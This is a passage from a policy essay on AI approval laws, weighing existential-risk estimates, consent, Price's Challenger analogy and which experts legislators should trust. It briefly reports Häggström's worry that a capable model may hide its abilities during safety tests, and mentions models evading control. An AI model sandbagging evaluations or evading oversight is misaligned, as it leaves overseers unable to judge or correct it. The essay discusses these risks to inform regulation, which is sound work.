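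Narayanan and Kapoor can keep their objection only if they extend the principle to cover disputed facts as well. The political philosopher John Rawls offers some support for this. He thought that when citizens argue about the most basic political questions, they should rely on scientific conclusions only if those are uncontroversial. But he meant questions about matters such as the constitution and basic rights. An approval requirement for a commercial product arguably doesn't raise a question of that kind, though a ban on publishing software might.

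The principle also depends on the assumption that leaving developers alone restricts nobody. A citizen who reasonably believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing her can reject a policy that lets companies go ahead, just as a developer can reject one that stops them. If both have a veto, neither policy is legitimate. Giving only the developer a veto requires a further reason to put his freedom above her safety.

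### Consent to an imposed risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI development to a taxi ride. The taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver asks a passenger and two relatives whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would obviously refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas AI companies have not asked 8 billion people whether they accept the risk from advanced AI.

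He admits that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from AI, and a new model can do far more good than the five minutes the driver saves. But AI puts far more lives at stake, and he thinks that, on balance, the differences give the companies an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. He wants developers to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small.

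The acceptable level of risk is partly a personal judgment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for advanced AI, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give a figure, but warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. An approval law that set a limit for each model would therefore also need a limit on the total risk.

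Doctors need a patient's informed consent before imposing a risk on them, but Häggström concedes that this rule does not transfer well to AI. If everyone on Earth could refuse, one person could stop any large project and technological progress would halt, but it would be misleading to call it informed consent if people could not refuse. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

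Democratic consent is more workable, but it does not determine how a legislature should vote. If voters elect a Congress that understands the danger and chooses to leave developers free, they have consented to the risk in Häggström's sense. His argument is a strong reason for elected representatives, rather than a few company executives, to make the decision. Democratic consent also leaves out people in other countries, who would share the danger but cannot vote in American elections.

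Requiring approval also harms people who did not consent, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. The state would be stopping willing developers from helping willing patients, which is more than withholding something of its own. This counts against the defence that a company imposes a risk by acting, whereas the state merely withholds a benefit. Häggström thinks current safety tests fail, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a clever model may hide its abilities. If he is right, his demand that developers prove safety would amount to a ban today.

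### Price's "big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thinks the size of a danger should determine how much evidence people demand. In his view, the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. It argues that the editors had no comparable body of expertise on their side, and that their dismissal was close to reckless when the stakes were so high.

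His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first agreed and recommended a delay. After one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, the managers overruled their engineers.

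NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure per flight, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100. Like the disagreement over AI, this thousandfold disagreement was about an event that had not yet happened. Challenger was then destroyed on the 25th shuttle flight. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. On the engineers' figure it was 22%, almost 900 times as high. The loss of Challenger was therefore enough to discredit the managers' number, but nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that caused human extinction.

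Price concludes from the case that decision-makers should listen to the people who know most about a system, and should distrust their own dislike of a messenger when it comes mainly from the message. He adds that they should expect anyone who would lose by a delay to attack the experts' motives. He acknowledges that the AI case is less clear, because Boisjoly's team had worked on the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that people fear.

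A more important difference for an approval law is the downside of caution. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed NASA by perhaps a few days, whereas an approval regime might cost $1 trillion, and some people believe it would increase the danger. Under Price's rule, a legislator may not ignore the risk, but she could respond with research, inspections or a prohibition. To choose among them, she still has to compare their benefits and drawbacks.

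In response to the worry about Pascal's mugging, Price accepts that a low enough bar could justify prohibiting almost anything, since anyone can claim that a sufficiently large disaster is possible. He would exclude the mugger by relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He also gives the familiar reply that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny.

The second step is sound if those probabilities deserve any trust. But the limit he proposes is very low. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He doesn't say whether the limit applies to each year or each model. If it's per year, the superforecasters' estimate is almost 500 times the limit. The limit is also a tenth of the one-in-a-million line that Lewis proposed for probabilities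 that might be Pascalian, so someone who enforced it strictly would sometimes be acting on tiny probabilities after all.

Price disagrees most sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor about who has to prove what. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in effect, want legislators to act like a court, since a law would restrict people who may have done nothing dangerous, while Price wants them to act like an emergency room. A mistaken approval law is less like a wrongful conviction than this comparison suggests, because nobody goes to prison merely for waiting for permission, but it could still waste far more than an unnecessary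 night in hospital.

### Three standards applied to the surveys

Legislators could adopt one of three rules. They could act only when most experts agree that the danger is serious, or whenever a credible minority thinks so and nobody has refuted that view, or only for reasons that no reasonable citizen could reject.

Tokson relies on the view of a majority of experts. He imagines scientists telling the head of an agency that most researchers think a new technology is "likely to be remarkably dangerous", and asks whether the agency should do nothing. The survey he cites is a weaker warning, because a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% thinks it probably won't happen.

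Whether a majority exists depends on the probability in question and on the group. According to the XPT quartiles in AI as Normal Technology, a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

| Chance of catastrophe | AI Impacts' newest survey | XPT AI experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
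| At least 0.1% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| At least 1% | Majority | Majority | Minority |
| At least 10% | 51% | Minority | Minority |

The XPT answers concern extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment and set no date. Even so, most people in each group put the danger at 0.1% or more. A legislator who wanted to act only on what all three majorities accept could use 0.1%, which comes to about 0.013% per decade if spread evenly to 2100. On the earlier assumptions about the value of American lives, a regime that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth about $60 billion over ten years. That might justify a narrow approval regime, but not one costing $1 trillion. If she relied only on the AI experts and used 1%, the regime would be worth about $600 billion.

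The majority standard fails if only a few people see a danger at first. Boisjoly and his colleagues would have lost a vote that included every manager at Thiokol and NASA. A majority that agrees about the danger may also disagree about the remedy. AI Impacts found that 34% of researchers favoured faster progress and 34% slower.

Under one standard, a legislature may act on the view of a credible minority of experts if nobody has refuted it. This resembles the "reputable scientific thought" that Justice Stevens accepted and the test in *Pfizer Animal Health*. It would clearly permit an approval regime for AI, because about a quarter of the answers in AI Impacts' newest survey put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or higher, and critics have not shown that those researchers are wrong.

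A rule that let legislatures act on the view of any credible, unrefuted minority of experts could justify both a law and its opposite. In *Jacobson*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a New York court's concession that "some physicians of great skill and repute" did not believe vaccination prevented smallpox. Others believed it caused disease. Under this rule, a legislature could have banned vaccination on their word. Narayanan and Kapoor are also a credible minority, and they think restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. Nobody has refuted that either, so the rule gives legislators no guidance on whether to restrict AI.

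A rule that lets legislators act on the view of a minority of experts works better with added conditions. It could require the minority to describe a specific mechanism, publish its evidence and answer the main objections, and require legislators to apply the same test to the claim that the law would backfire. The vaccination sceptics would then have had to explain a century of contrary experience. Defenders of AI approval could describe a specific mechanism, but experts disagree about whether they have met the other conditions, so legislators would have to judge the quality of the arguments for themselves.

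One standard would let a legislature act only on reasons that no reasonable citizen could reject. A strict version would permit little beyond measures that are useful on almost any view, such as protecting whistleblowers or fixing vulnerable software. It would not let a legislature require approval on the basis of extinction estimates, because a reasonable person can consider all of those estimates worthless. It might allow an approval requirement for models that examiners have observed helping to make a virus, since the evidence could be shown to anyone with the necessary security clearance.

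This standard is meant to protect developers from speculative laws, and it does. But it fails when the evidence can't become conclusive until it is too late to act, and it treats existing law as fair by default. Legislators could keep its best feature by requiring that the reasons for a law be public and open to challenge, without requiring that everyone accept them. A stepwise estimate like Carlsmith's would meet that weaker requirement, but a survey median that respondents never explained would not.

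### Whose expertise counts?

All these standards except the last require someone to decide who the experts are. Machine-learning researchers know most about how current systems work, and safety researchers have spent the most time studying how a system might escape control. Superforecasters have the best record of assigning probabilities to uncertain events. None of these groups is especially qualified to estimate how well a new government agency would perform.

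Narayanan and Kapoor think that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that trained forecasters predict better than specialists. They think policymakers should ignore simple surveys of researchers, which Tokson treats as the considered warning of the people who know AI best. But the research on forecasters mostly concerns events that resolve within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented events. By that reasoning, the superforecasters' advantage may disappear when they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI.

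Selection could distort the estimates of each group. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who expect it to be harmless may never think about it long enough to enter a tournament. Those who doubt AI's benefits may never become AI researchers. The XPT also rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, because the outcomes would not be known for decades. AI as Normal Technology warns that this could make forecasters cluster around already published numbers, so future agreement among them may be weaker evidence than it looks.

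Non-response could undo a claim that most researchers are worried, but not a claim that a substantial number are, so it matters more if the legislature's standard requires a majority. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts emailed replied, and 51% of the answers put the danger at 10% or more. If only 30% of those who didn't reply would have answered that way, the true share would be about 32% (0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%), which is less than a majority. But about 760 of the answers would still have put the danger at 10% or more.

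Money could bias the estimates in either direction. Employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares, have a reason to play down the danger because they lose money if a law delays their products. The *Nature* editorial raised the opposite possibility, that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and distracts from regulation of present harms. Safety researchers depend on grants and jobs that exist because people are worried. Critics of regulation can have consulting contracts or investments.

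Amodei's motives, for example, are hard to read. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25% while leading a company that builds the technology. This could be an honest statement against his own interest, or an advertisement for how powerful his products will be. It could also reflect a belief that humanity is safer if his company gets there first, which Häggström suggests as one reason such leaders carry on. The estimate is the same in each case, so guessing at his motives doesn't help a legislator decide whether it is right.

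A legislator can do better by dividing the question among the groups of experts. Machine-learning researchers could testify about what the next generation of models will be able to do, safety researchers about how those models could evade control, and economists about the cost of delay. Superforecasters could then hear this testimony and estimate the chance of each step toward a catastrophe. Price suggests that national academies, which stand somewhat apart from the dispute, could help improve the debate. Congress could ask one to run this process and require every witness to disclose shares, grants and employers. If the groups still gave very different figures for one step, legislators would at least know which disagreement their vote depended on.
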